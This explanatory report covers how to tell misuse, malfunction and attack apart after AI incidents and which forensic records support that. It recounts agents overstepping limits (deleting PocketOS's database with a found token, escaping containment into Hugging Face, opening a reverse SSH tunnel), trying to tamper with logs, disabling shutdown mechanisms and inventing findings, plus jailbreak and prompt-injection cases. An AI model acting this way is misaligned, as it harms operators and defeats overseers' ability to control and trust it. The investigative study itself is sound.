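# Telling misuse, malfunction and attack apart after an AI incident

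## What misuse, malfunction and attack mean

An AI incident is an event in which the use or behaviour of an AI system causes harm. The cause may be misuse, where somebody used the system to do harm; malfunction, where the system failed without anyone intending it to; or an attack, where somebody tampered with the system. The cause determines what needs fixing, and it can also determine who pays for the damage and which authorities must be told. The cause is often hard to find because the damage can look the same in all three cases.

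The deletion of PocketOS's data counts as a malfunction because nobody involved wanted it to happen. PocketOS handles bookings and payments for car-rental businesses, and on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database and backups. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps.) The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, it was working on a task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that engineers use for testing. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to run the command that deleted the data, and that the hosting company, Railway, did not ask for confirmation. Railway later restored the data.

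In 2025 a hacker deliberately tried to cause much the same result. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker added a prompt to Amazon's coding assistant Q telling it to "delete file-system and cloud resources", and that Amazon released the altered version to users. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. If it had run, users would have lost files much as PocketOS did, and the cause would have been an attack. Misuse could cause a similar loss without any technical skill, for example if an agent obeyed an employee who told it to delete the company's customer records on their last day.

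Three questions separate these cases.

| | Did anyone intend the harm? | Did that person have authorised access? | Did someone compromise the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malfunction | No | Does not arise | No |
| Attack | Usually | No | Yes |

Misuse is harm caused by an AI system doing what a person with ordinary access intended it to do. Malfunction is harm caused by the AI system behaving in a way that neither its user nor an outsider intended. An attack is harm caused by someone who compromised the AI system, its inputs or its data without authorisation.

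The table's entry for attacks includes "usually" because an intruder may have a goal other than the damage. The Amazon hacker, for example, claimed to be exposing the company's "security theater". Authority depends on the act as well as the login. An engineer who is allowed to read the training data but secretly corrupts it has attacked the system.

The labels describe the AI system that did the harm, whatever the event looked like to the victim. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To Hugging Face, this was an ordinary break-in. Yet OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, attributes the harm to the AI system's "malfunction and unauthorized use", because the trouble began with the agents and nobody had tampered with them.

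### The parts of an AI system and the people around it

The model is one component of an AI system. It is a very large mathematical function, and its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how it behaves. Ordinary software feeds it text and acts on its output. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for how to report AI security incidents, distinguishes the model from the system so that a report can state which one an attacker exploited. In the Amazon case, AWS's account covers the assistant's code but not the model's weights.

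A model's context is all the input it has when it produces an output. It normally begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company running the model. The user's messages come next, followed by any documents the model opens. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out, for instance by running a command. The software adds the result to the context and the model continues. An outsider's words can enter the context this way, since a web page or a file arrives as text, just as the user's request did.

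Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. Anthropic reviewed security exercises after four of its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In those exercises, the models alternated between reasoning and tool calls for hours with no human turn. A run's transcript is the stored record of its context, outputs and tool calls. A separate program or model, called a monitor, may read the activity and flag what looks wrong.

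What counts as ordinary access depends on a person's role. The developer trains the model and controls its weights, the operator builds or runs a service on it and writes the system prompt, and the user types the requests. Rewriting the system prompt is part of an operator's job, but a user who manages to do it has probably compromised the system. Hoffmann (2025) calls the operator a "deployer" in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incidents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In the study's example of an insurance company that offers customers a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the customers are the users. One party can hold two roles, as PocketOS did when it deployed the agent that deleted its database and was also the customer using it. The AI Incident Database lists Cursor,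 its maker Anysphere, and Anthropic as the developers in that case.

### How existing schemes sort incidents

Bodies that track or respond to AI incidents do not all define these categories the same way. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes two categories. "AI under attack" covers cases where an adversary compromises the AI system. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system that nobody has compromised. Under the working definition, an attack puts at risk, "without lawful authority", at least one of three properties used in computer security: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and behaviour stay as they should be) or availability (the system works when needed). Prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions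 in material the model reads, and the poisoning of training data both count as attacks.

This distinction is sensible for responders. After a compromise, they need to find how the attacker got in and close that route, and Bieringer and colleagues likewise argue that incidents involving an attacker require collecting different information. But the other category groups culprits with victims, such as a criminal who gets a model's help with a bioweapon and a person misled by a fact that a chatbot invented.

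Hoffmann sorts incidents by intent. She derived six "mechanisms" from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Intentional harm includes misuse, attacks, and "harm by design", where the developer also intended the harm, as with apps made to produce sexual images of people without their consent. Unintentional harm includes AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system works as built but is used in the wrong setting. Amazon's product search, for example, ranked books with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones. That counts as a malfunction under the definitions used here, though it fits loosely because nothing broke.

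Intent is also harder to split into two categories than the scheme implies, as Hoffmann acknowledges. Negligence and reckless disregard fall between accident and malice, and she treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. Suppose an employee tells an agent to delete what they wrongly believe is a test copy. The agent does what the employee meant it to do, but nobody wanted the loss. Recording the instruction and the motive separately is better than forcing the case into one category.

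The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to code reports from the same database, records the entity presented as the main cause (AI, human or other), the intent, the timing relative to deployment and a subject category. It codes the PocketOS incident as AI, unintentional and post-deployment, in the category "lack of capability or robustness". The AI Incident Database shows 988 incidents with MIT codes, of which 699 have AI as the entity, 281 a human and 8 something else. Of the 988, 416 are coded as intentional, so at least 127 must be coded as both AI and intentional, even if every incident in the other two groups was intentional. An incident with both codes did not necessarily involve a scheming AI, because the intent code records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and its definition includes an AI that somebody deliberately programmed to deceive.

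These schemes can classify the same case differently. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company named GTG-1002. Anthropic treated the operation as misuse of its models. According to the AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* entry, the group allegedly jailbroke the coding agent Claude Code, meaning that it prompted the model in a way that got around its refusals, and used it to automate 80–90% of its intrusions. The NIST slides list nearly the same scenario, a state actor using several accounts for offensive hacking, under misuse. Hoffmann, however, counts jailbreaking as an attack on the AI system, so under her scheme the campaign is an attack that enabled misuse. The entity is hard to code under MIT's scheme because people ran the campaign but the AI carried out most of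 it.

The disagreement between NIST and CSET is about whether talking a model out of its refusals compromises its integrity. If it does, every jailbreaker is an attacker. The narrower reading, on which it does not, is more useful after an incident because it separates two people an investigator would look for in different places: a customer who typed a request, and a stranger who reached the system without the customer's knowledge. On that reading, GTG-1002 is misuse. Hoffmann calls a jailbreaker's own prompts "prompt injection attacks", which can hide the difference. NIST's slides list that term under attacks, and in this report it means only instructions that an outsider has planted.

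### Mistake and misalignment

Malfunction covers both mistakes and misalignment. In a mistake, the system causes harm without registering that it is doing so. In misalignment, the system acts against what its user or developer wanted, and its reasoning or behaviour shows that it registered this. The distinction follows *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that groups risks by the remedies that work on them. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. For misalignment, the paper requires that the system "knowingly" cause harm, but it uses the word broadly. The system need not be plotting anything, and the wider sense includes a bias that training has made instinctive and harm that the model does not try to hide.

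The difference matters because it determines the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, imagines a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was trying to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive controls. Shah and colleagues recommend treating such a model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring it closely.

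The opposite error also does harm. The same post describes an experiment in which models working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. The instructions had not made clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but it stopped once the researchers specified which had priority. A developer who had shelved the model would have lost a useful product over a problem that a clearer instruction could fix.

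*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides model errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is incoherent. A model can make the same honest mistake every time, so consistency alone does not prove misalignment.

Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic first described three of the break-ins mentioned above as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet and the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. After a fuller review, it called them misalignment. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model had recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target and almost never questioned this. Anthropic calls that recklessness and classes it as misalignment. On a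 strict reading of "knowingly", it is closer to a mistake about permission. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which gives that reading some support. Knowing that the model recognised the company as real but did not realise it lacked permission helps an engineer more than either label.

### When more than one label applies

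A jailbreak is misuse, because the user wanted the harmful result, and it is also a failure of safeguards, because the developer had trained the model to refuse and the model complied. It is debatable how much the failure should count against the developer. Hoffmann points out that a model cannot reliably tell a malicious request from an innocent one, and that guardrails against phishing emails will probably block some ordinary emails too. She argues that a system nobody could misuse would often be barely useful. One successful jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the developer was careless, though the evidence would be much stronger if the developer had known about the jailbreak and left it unfixed for months.

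Prompt injection raises the same problem from the attacker's side. Whoever plants the instructions is responsible for planting them, but the product also let them take effect. A bulletin from AWS (2025) describes how a malicious file could lead Amazon's Q assistant to run certain commands without asking the user. In July 2025, Amazon changed the product to require a person's confirmation for those commands. Such a simple fix suggests that the earlier design had a defect, but does not settle the point, since companies also tighten products that were reasonable when they shipped, and some weaknesses in AI models, as Hoffmann notes, may have no effective patch.

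Misuse can also combine with misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, and they present their categories as overlapping. Incident databases have more trouble with overlap. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a trial in which the language models had to choose one category from each list, and suggests scoring the relevance of every category in future.

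An investigator can look for a single answer to some questions, such as whether the order to delete a database came from the user, from text that somebody planted, or from the model's own reasoning. But there are usually several reasons why the order succeeded. At PocketOS, the agent chose to delete the data, but it could do so only because a file it could read contained a token with broad permissions and because Railway's interface ran the command without asking for confirmation. The backups were lost too because they were stored so close to the live data. An investigator who stopped at "malfunction" would not have worked out how much each of these causes contributed to the damage.

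## The records an AI system leaves and who holds them

Investigators reconstruct an incident by comparing records that different computers made of the same events, because a single record is often ambiguous. For example, a firewall may log that a server contacted an unfamiliar address, but the entry looks the same whether an intruder, an employee or an AI agent opened the connection. A record from another system can show which of them did.

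Alibaba's researchers had this problem while training ROME, an agent for software tasks. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on the model, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. The violations included traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach machines on the internal network. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, caused by an outside intruder or badly configured network controls. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with the records of those runs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The model's logs contained the tool calls that had led to the connections. In one episode, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel,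 an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer send commands back in, bypassing a firewall that screens incoming traffic.

The matching timestamps pointed to malfunction rather than a break-in, and the task prompts made misuse less likely because none of them asked for tunnels or mining. An attacker could still have planted instructions in a file that the agent opened, which would have left the same commands in the logs. To rule this out, investigators would need to read everything in the agent's context before each command and find out who controlled the address at the far end of the tunnel. The paper's account of the incident does not mention either check.

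The firewall recorded the tunnel's traffic, but the agent's own tool log might have missed the tunnel. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an automatic check that compares the destinations in a tool log with a list of permitted ones. This check could have caught the tunnel if ROME opened it with a tool that records destinations, but not if ROME opened it inside a shell command.

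### What each record shows

*FALC* (Forensic AI Life Cycle; Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the records that each stage of an AI system's life leaves behind, from design documents to billing data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks records by how quickly they disappear. The table below draws on both papers and adds how each record can help distinguish misuse, malfunction and attack. Retention depends on settings and contracts, so the table gives the conditions under which a record survives instead of a number of days.

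| Record | What it shows | Who usually holds it | How long it survives | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What people asked for and what the model answered | Operator, developer, sometimes the user's device | Often only as long as the request, unless somebody logs it | Misuse from malfunction |
| Tool-call logs | Which actions the agent took, and in what order | Operator | As long as the agent software keeps them | The agent's actions from a human intruder's |
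| Retrieved documents | Outside text that entered the context | Operator, or the owner of the source | Until someone edits or removes them | Prompt injection from malfunction |
| Account and payment data | Which account used the system, and how heavily | Developer, operator, payment company | Providers typically keep usage and billing records | Misuse by a customer from use of a stolen account |
| Network and credential logs | Which machine connected where, and with which key | Operator, cloud host, victim | As long as the holder chooses; uncaptured traffic is gone at once | A break-in from the agent's own activity |
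| Chain of thought | The reasoning the model wrote before acting | Developer, sometimes the operator | Only if somebody saves it | Mistake from misalignment |
| Monitor alerts | What looked wrong, and when | Whoever runs the monitor | As long as the holder chooses | Little alone, but they show where to look |
| Model version and configuration | Which model, system prompt and settings were in use | Developer and operator | Until the next update, unless somebody archives them | A changed system from a changed input |
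| Training data | What the model learned from | Developer and its suppliers | Usually the longest of all | Data poisoning from an accidental flaw |
| Weights | The trained model itself | Developer, or anyone if the weights are public | As long as someone keeps that version | A tampered model from the original |

A credential log identifies the key that was used, but not who used it. In the PocketOS case, it would show that a valid token was used to delete the database, but not that an agent was using the token. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026), an engineer at Capital One, recommends giving every agent its own identity and a named owner, because shared accounts and borrowed tokens make actions hard to attribute. Goli also wants companies to record the permissions in force when the agent acted. A written policy of minimal access does not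 prove that the agent had minimal access when it acted.

Staeves and colleagues note that unusual usage in billing data may be an early sign of misuse, and that these records may be the only evidence left when investigators cannot reach the model.

Investigators have to collect the shortest-lived records first, a rule that Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt from ordinary computer forensics. The memory of the chips running the model comes first, because the next request may overwrite it. Recovering it usually requires equipment installed before the incident. The assembled context comes second, followed by network traffic and tool calls in transit. Weights and training data come last. The victim is at a disadvantage, because the short-lived records exist only if someone turned on logging beforehand, and the weights and training data usually belong to the developer.

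Logs may be deleted before anyone discovers an incident. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got round access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 while researching spending on medicines. The agency, Services Australia, was not told until 10 September, twelve weeks later. If it had kept its logs for only 30 days, the entries from June would already have been deleted.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

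Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the conclusions an investigator can draw depend first on the access they have. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer made the model. Grey-box access covers what surrounds the model in use, such as logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour.

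They illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, prompt injection, a model update or weak controls on the transaction tool.

- The developer, with white-box access, links the steering to poisoned examples in the data used to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further for a particular purpose. The paper grades this finding as high confidence.
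- The firm has grey-box access. It finds that the suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the checks on transactions ran as configured. This earns medium confidence.
- The regulator, with black-box access, builds a surrogate, a stand-in model that imitates the original. It can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in its inputs. By then, the developer has also updated the model. The result is a low-confidence finding.

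The grades are a reasonable starting point, but access alone does not justify them. The developer's finding depends on tracing behaviour to particular training examples, and the paper warns that techniques for doing this are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently in large models. Good logs can be stronger evidence than a doubtful analysis of weights. Alibaba had white-box access to ROME but identified the source of the traffic from firewall records and tool logs, which a company renting the model could also have kept.

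Real access is also patchier than these categories, as the authors acknowledge. An investigator may have logs but no system prompt, or weights but no training data. Much depends on how far the company cooperates. For the Hugging Face intrusion, three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

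The label "grey box" can mislead because sources define it differently. *Towards AI forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2023) uses it for an investigator who lacks the source code but can observe a running model's memory, including the activity of its artificial neurons. Under the 2026 definition, a grey-box investigator cannot see inside the model at all. An incident report is therefore clearer if it lists the records the investigators obtained.

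### Where the methods run out

The 2026 process model is a grid of the three levels of access and four investigation phases: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mark a gap in all four black-box cells. Developers have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence to outsiders. Investigators cannot verify which version of a hosted model produced the harm, or quantify the reliability of results from a surrogate. There are no agreed standards for presenting such findings in court or expressing their uncertainty. The white-box and grey-box cells contain more established methods, but also problems, such as documents that change and models that answer the same prompt differently across runs.

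Staeves and colleagues come at the problem from the questions that investigators ask. For each pairing of a question with a type of record, they judge whether established methods can obtain the record and whether they can analyse it. Obtaining records rarely troubles them, since AI systems are computer programs and leave traces in the usual places, although the law may still prevent access. Analysis is harder:

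- Established methods suffice for finding out what a user typed, which actions the AI took, where training data came from and whether someone replaced the model during deployment.
- Detecting alterations to training data generally requires adapted methods, because the datasets are too large to read and automatic detection of anomalies is unreliable.
- Investigators need new methods to work out how data or training settings changed a model, what purpose its maker had in mind, or whether a user's input caused a particular action.

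That last question is central to telling misuse from malfunction. An investigator may be able to prove that a user typed a request and that an agent later deleted a database, yet have no accepted forensic method for proving that the request caused the deletion. The paper also lists "user interactions and intent" among the questions that established methods can answer. This is optimistic about intent, because a log preserves the words a person typed, and people can type the same words for different reasons.

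The two papers give different advice about where to look. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say training data and weights are often the most probative evidence. Staeves and colleagues would usually start with policies, audits and version histories, and often leave the model until last because no reliable method for analysing it exists. They tested their catalogue on the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. Of the 30 AI-related records they list from the case file, 26 are governance records such as policies and audits, four are inputs to the car's system or outputs from it, and none is a set of weights. But that investigation concerned the developer and the safety driver, so it is weak evidence about cases where an outsider may have interfered. Documents can show that a company tested its agent badly, but investigators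 who suspect data poisoning eventually have to examine the data.

### Making records trustworthy

An agent that can run commands may be able to edit the log of its own actions if the log is stored on the machine where the agent runs. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators at OpenAI, reports that agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs.

The first precaution is to have a separate system write the log and to make sure the agent cannot change it. In Alibaba's training setup, a convenient place for the log was the proxy that handled every request from the agent's sandbox, the closed environment where it worked, to the model. Alibaba built the proxy to keep training consistent with deployment, but each request passing through it carried the agent's full context. If the agent could not interfere with the proxy, a log written there would capture that context, which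 otherwise tends to disappear with the request.

Append-only storage adds a second protection because it allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones. If someone gets around it and alters an old entry, a hash chain can reveal the change. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and in a chain each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint. Suppose a log records how many files an agent deleted at each step: 12, then 40, then 7. A toy fingerprint could start at 0, and each step would multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the new number and keep the last two digits.

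| Step | Original log | After someone changes 40 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 × 3 + 12 = 12 | 0 × 3 + 12 = 12 |
| 2 | 12 × 3 + 40 = 76 | 12 × 3 + 4 = 40 |
| 3 | 76 × 3 + 7 = 235, keep 35 | 40 × 3 + 7 = 127, keep 27 |

Anyone who wrote down the original final fingerprint, 35, can tell that the log was edited. The toy version is easy to cheat because many different logs produce 35. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which make it impractical to find a second log with the same fingerprint.

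A forger who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint. The log's keeper therefore sends the latest fingerprint to someone else at regular intervals, or signs it with a secret key on a machine that the agent cannot reach. Even then, the chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the system wrote them, and it will still look intact if the software failed to record an action.

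Files that change need snapshots as well. An operator can save dated copies of its document store, the agent's memory and the configuration, and a developer can fingerprint and sign its weights and datasets. Hosted models are harder to identify after an incident, because the developer may update one before the investigation, leaving outsiders to test a different model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. The version name a developer reports does not provide this link, because outsiders cannot verify it. Even with attestation, the same model may not repeat the harmful action, so one harmless rerun does not rule it out as the cause.

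### Retention and privacy

A log detailed enough to reconstruct an incident will also contain whatever people typed, including any medical details, passwords and trade secrets. EU data protection law lets companies keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires. An investigator may want the full text years later, but keeping every conversation for that reason would create a new risk for every innocent user. Goli suggests more detailed logging for agents that could do more harm, so an agent that summarises public documents needs less logging than one that can move money or alter records.

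Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs after the model responds. This protects the customer's secrets, but the customer may hold the only copy of a conversation. If the developer suspects misuse and the customer blames the model, the developer has no copy of its own to check the customer's transcript against.

A signed receipt could ease that conflict. With each answer, the developer would return a signed fingerprint of the prompt, the output and the model version, and then delete the text. If the customer later produced a transcript, an investigator could check it against the receipt. This would provide part of the attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun want without requiring the developer to keep conversations. However, the method fails if the customer has also deleted the transcript, which a customer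 with something to hide has a reason to do.

Deletion by one company does not always remove every copy. Staeves and colleagues point out that AI services may share or sell tracking data about their users to third parties, from whom investigators may still be able to get it. Deletion also leaves traces, such as deletion logs and certificates of destruction. The life-cycle model does not include these, because deliberate destruction of evidence is left for separate work. Disclosure law determines how far a court can compel a company to hand over what remains.

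### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but these duties do not apply yet. Under an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

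Three articles matter here.

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the deployer (the Act's term for the operator). Remote biometric identification systems have a more specific minimum, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.
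- Article 19 covers providers, roughly the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.
- *Article 26* gives deployers the same six-month minimum, with the same exception, for the logs that they control.

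Six months of records would have been enough in the Australian case, where the delay was twelve weeks, but may not be enough for poisoned training data, whose effects can stay hidden longer. Article 12 also does not mention prompts, tool calls or chains of thought, and does not require hash chains or signatures. A company could therefore comply and still lack the log entry needed to tell prompt injection from malfunction.

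Many systems will fall outside these duties. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS is probably not high-risk under the Act. Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems on the market before the starting date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The July 2026 amendments also let the European Commission's AI Office, for the systems it supervises, order a company to keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance with the Act. This could help after an incident, but an order cannot recover logs that the company has already deleted.

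## Evidence of what the user intended

Prompts are usually the best record of what a user wanted, but users can lie to a model, so investigators have to check the prompts against what else the user did.

Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, collected prompt logs that hackers and vulnerability researchers had left on machines running coding agents such as Claude Code. These logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so intent is probably easier to read in them than it usually is.

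### Signs of intent and their innocent readings

An explicit request for something harmful is the clearest sign that the user intended harm. Novelists, teachers and security staff also make such requests, but they rarely need a working tool aimed at a real target. In one of Talos's cases, no conversation survived, but the operator's standing instructions to the model did. They described how to extract login credentials from exposed files, test them and copy whatever they unlocked. Curiosity might explain a single prompt, but it is less likely to explain instructions that apply to every session.

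A user who tries again after a refusal has at least learned that the model treats the request as harmful. But models sometimes wrongly refuse legitimate security work, so the user may have reworded the request to get on with the job. The changes between attempts can help distinguish the two cases, because someone with a real job can add details about it, whereas someone hiding a purpose is more likely to remove the details that caused the refusal. Talos also saw one user abandon a model with safeguards and complete the task with an uncensored version.

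Splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces can keep a model from recognising the whole. Talos found users spreading risky work across sessions and files, and one group that used neutral verbs throughout its platform so that the model had nothing to refuse. But programmers split up ordinary projects in the same way, and coding agents often do it without being asked. Splitting is therefore weak evidence of harmful intent unless the user also hid the purpose that connected the pieces.

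Claims of authority are easier to check because the proof lies outside the conversation. Users in Talos's logs often got help by saying they owned the equipment or were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. One user claimed to be testing a home network's protection against floods of traffic. Later prompts concerned nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which the user apparently controlled but described to the model as virtual machines.

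An honest tester should be able to produce a contract or the bounty's rules, though they may have misread the limits of their permission. Even a true claim of bounty work does not rule out misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into.

What the user did with the output can clarify their intent when the prompts don't. Running an attack tool against a stranger's server is much stronger evidence than asking for the tool. But the record often doesn't show what happened after the request. One of Talos's subjects, a bulk-mail operator, had a model draft a campaign containing made-up claims. The logs contain the messages the model wrote but don't establish that anyone sent them. Even if somebody did use a harmful output, it may not have been the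 person who requested it, since files get shared and stolen.

### From one conversation to a pattern

Most people who ask about hacking don't intend to harm anyone, so one conversation proves little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 people who ask a model to scan a network intends harm, and that these people are ten times as likely as the rest to claim vaguely that they are security testers. The claim raises the chance of harmful intent from 0.1% to only about 1%. A second sign of the same strength raises it to about 9%, and a third to about 50%.

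The arithmetic is valid only if the signs are independent. If one script sends the same suspicious prompt from ten accounts, the prompt counts as one sign, although the use of ten accounts is a separate fact that needs explaining. Investigators also need grounds for linking the accounts, such as a shared payment card, target or unusual tool. A shared network connection is a weak link, because colleagues use the same office network and thousands of strangers may connect through the same privacy service.

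Anthropic's case against GTG-1002, the state-sponsored espionage group, depended on a pattern of this kind. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. Their software then gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation, in mid-September 2025, because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

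The operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The cover story of a security test could be true only if all of them had hired the same testers. Claude also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which a security test does not require.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak there were thousands of requests, several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. These are good reasons to think software was driving the operation, but they do not support an exact percentage, because the report does not define a unit of work. In the report's example of one break-in, Claude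 worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the human share would be around 3–4%, well below the 10–20% that Anthropic estimates overall.

When judging intent, which tasks the humans did matters more than how much of the work they did. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials and made the final decisions about which data to take. Someone who reviews and approves a plan for a break-in intends the break-in, even if they do little of the work.

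Outside critics objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical details that security companies normally release, such as internet addresses, domain names, file fingerprints, sample commands or log extracts. Other companies could have used these to search their own logs for the same attackers and test Anthropic's account. Anthropic's report also quotes no prompts, so readers have to trust its description of the cover story. SecureWorld (2025), a security news site, notes that Anthropic had "high confidence" in Chinese state sponsorship. Anthropic's report does not explain that confidence, and attributing a cyberattack to a state usually takes evidence from beyond one company's logs. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details while working with the authorities, but the public evidence is still the company's own summary of records that only it can see.

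Those records also needed checking, because Claude often overstated its findings during the operation and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen credentials that did not work. An investigator who believed every success reported in the transcripts would have counted too many victims. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

The company's September 2026 report, which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, partly answers the critics by including indicators of compromise for several groups, such as the addresses attackers connected from. It also warns that the skill of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that until recently required a team.

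One group in the report, GTG-10007, shows that intent can be clear when the motive is not. There is little doubt that its operators meant to break into systems, but it is much less certain whether they did so for a government, for practice or for a career. The group's agents scouted foreign government networks and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. Yet two of the operators were undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking, and the operators reserved their hands-on work for victims inside China.

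### The account holder and the person typing

Like a credential log, a prompt log identifies the account but not the person using it.

METR (2026) described how an attacker used its account for three weeks. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A flaw in the AI-written application silently disabled the login, which exposed the server to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, a secret code that lets software use a model and bill an account for it, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also installed a key of their own so that they could return. They then used about $600,000 worth of public models, on credits that the developer had given METR for free.

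METR missed this because its staff were used to large evaluations and to spurious error messages about usage limits. The internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that had hit those limits, and the free credits had no spending ceiling. Staff began investigating once they recognised that the increase did not come from any evaluation. They traced it to the researcher's server, copied the disk for examination and replaced the credentials on the server.

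All of those requests appeared to the developer to come from METR. If the thief had used the models to attack somebody, the logs would have attributed the requests to METR, and hacking prompts would have looked unremarkable because METR routinely tests AI models. The theft was an attack on METR's system, so the thief's later prompts are not evidence of what METR intended.

Anthropic's 2026 report lists "cover" as one of three benefits of a stolen key, along with resale value and free computing. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the legitimate owners'. Another group sold discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic logins. A customer of that service might sincerely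 report that Claude had given a harmful answer when Claude had never received the question.

A guilty customer can also claim that someone stole their key. Investigators can test this by looking for a sudden change in how the account is used, such as new addresses, different software or a different subject, though a new employee could cause all three. An unfamiliar login key on the customer's server is better evidence of theft if it appeared before the disputed requests.

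### Agents with no known operator

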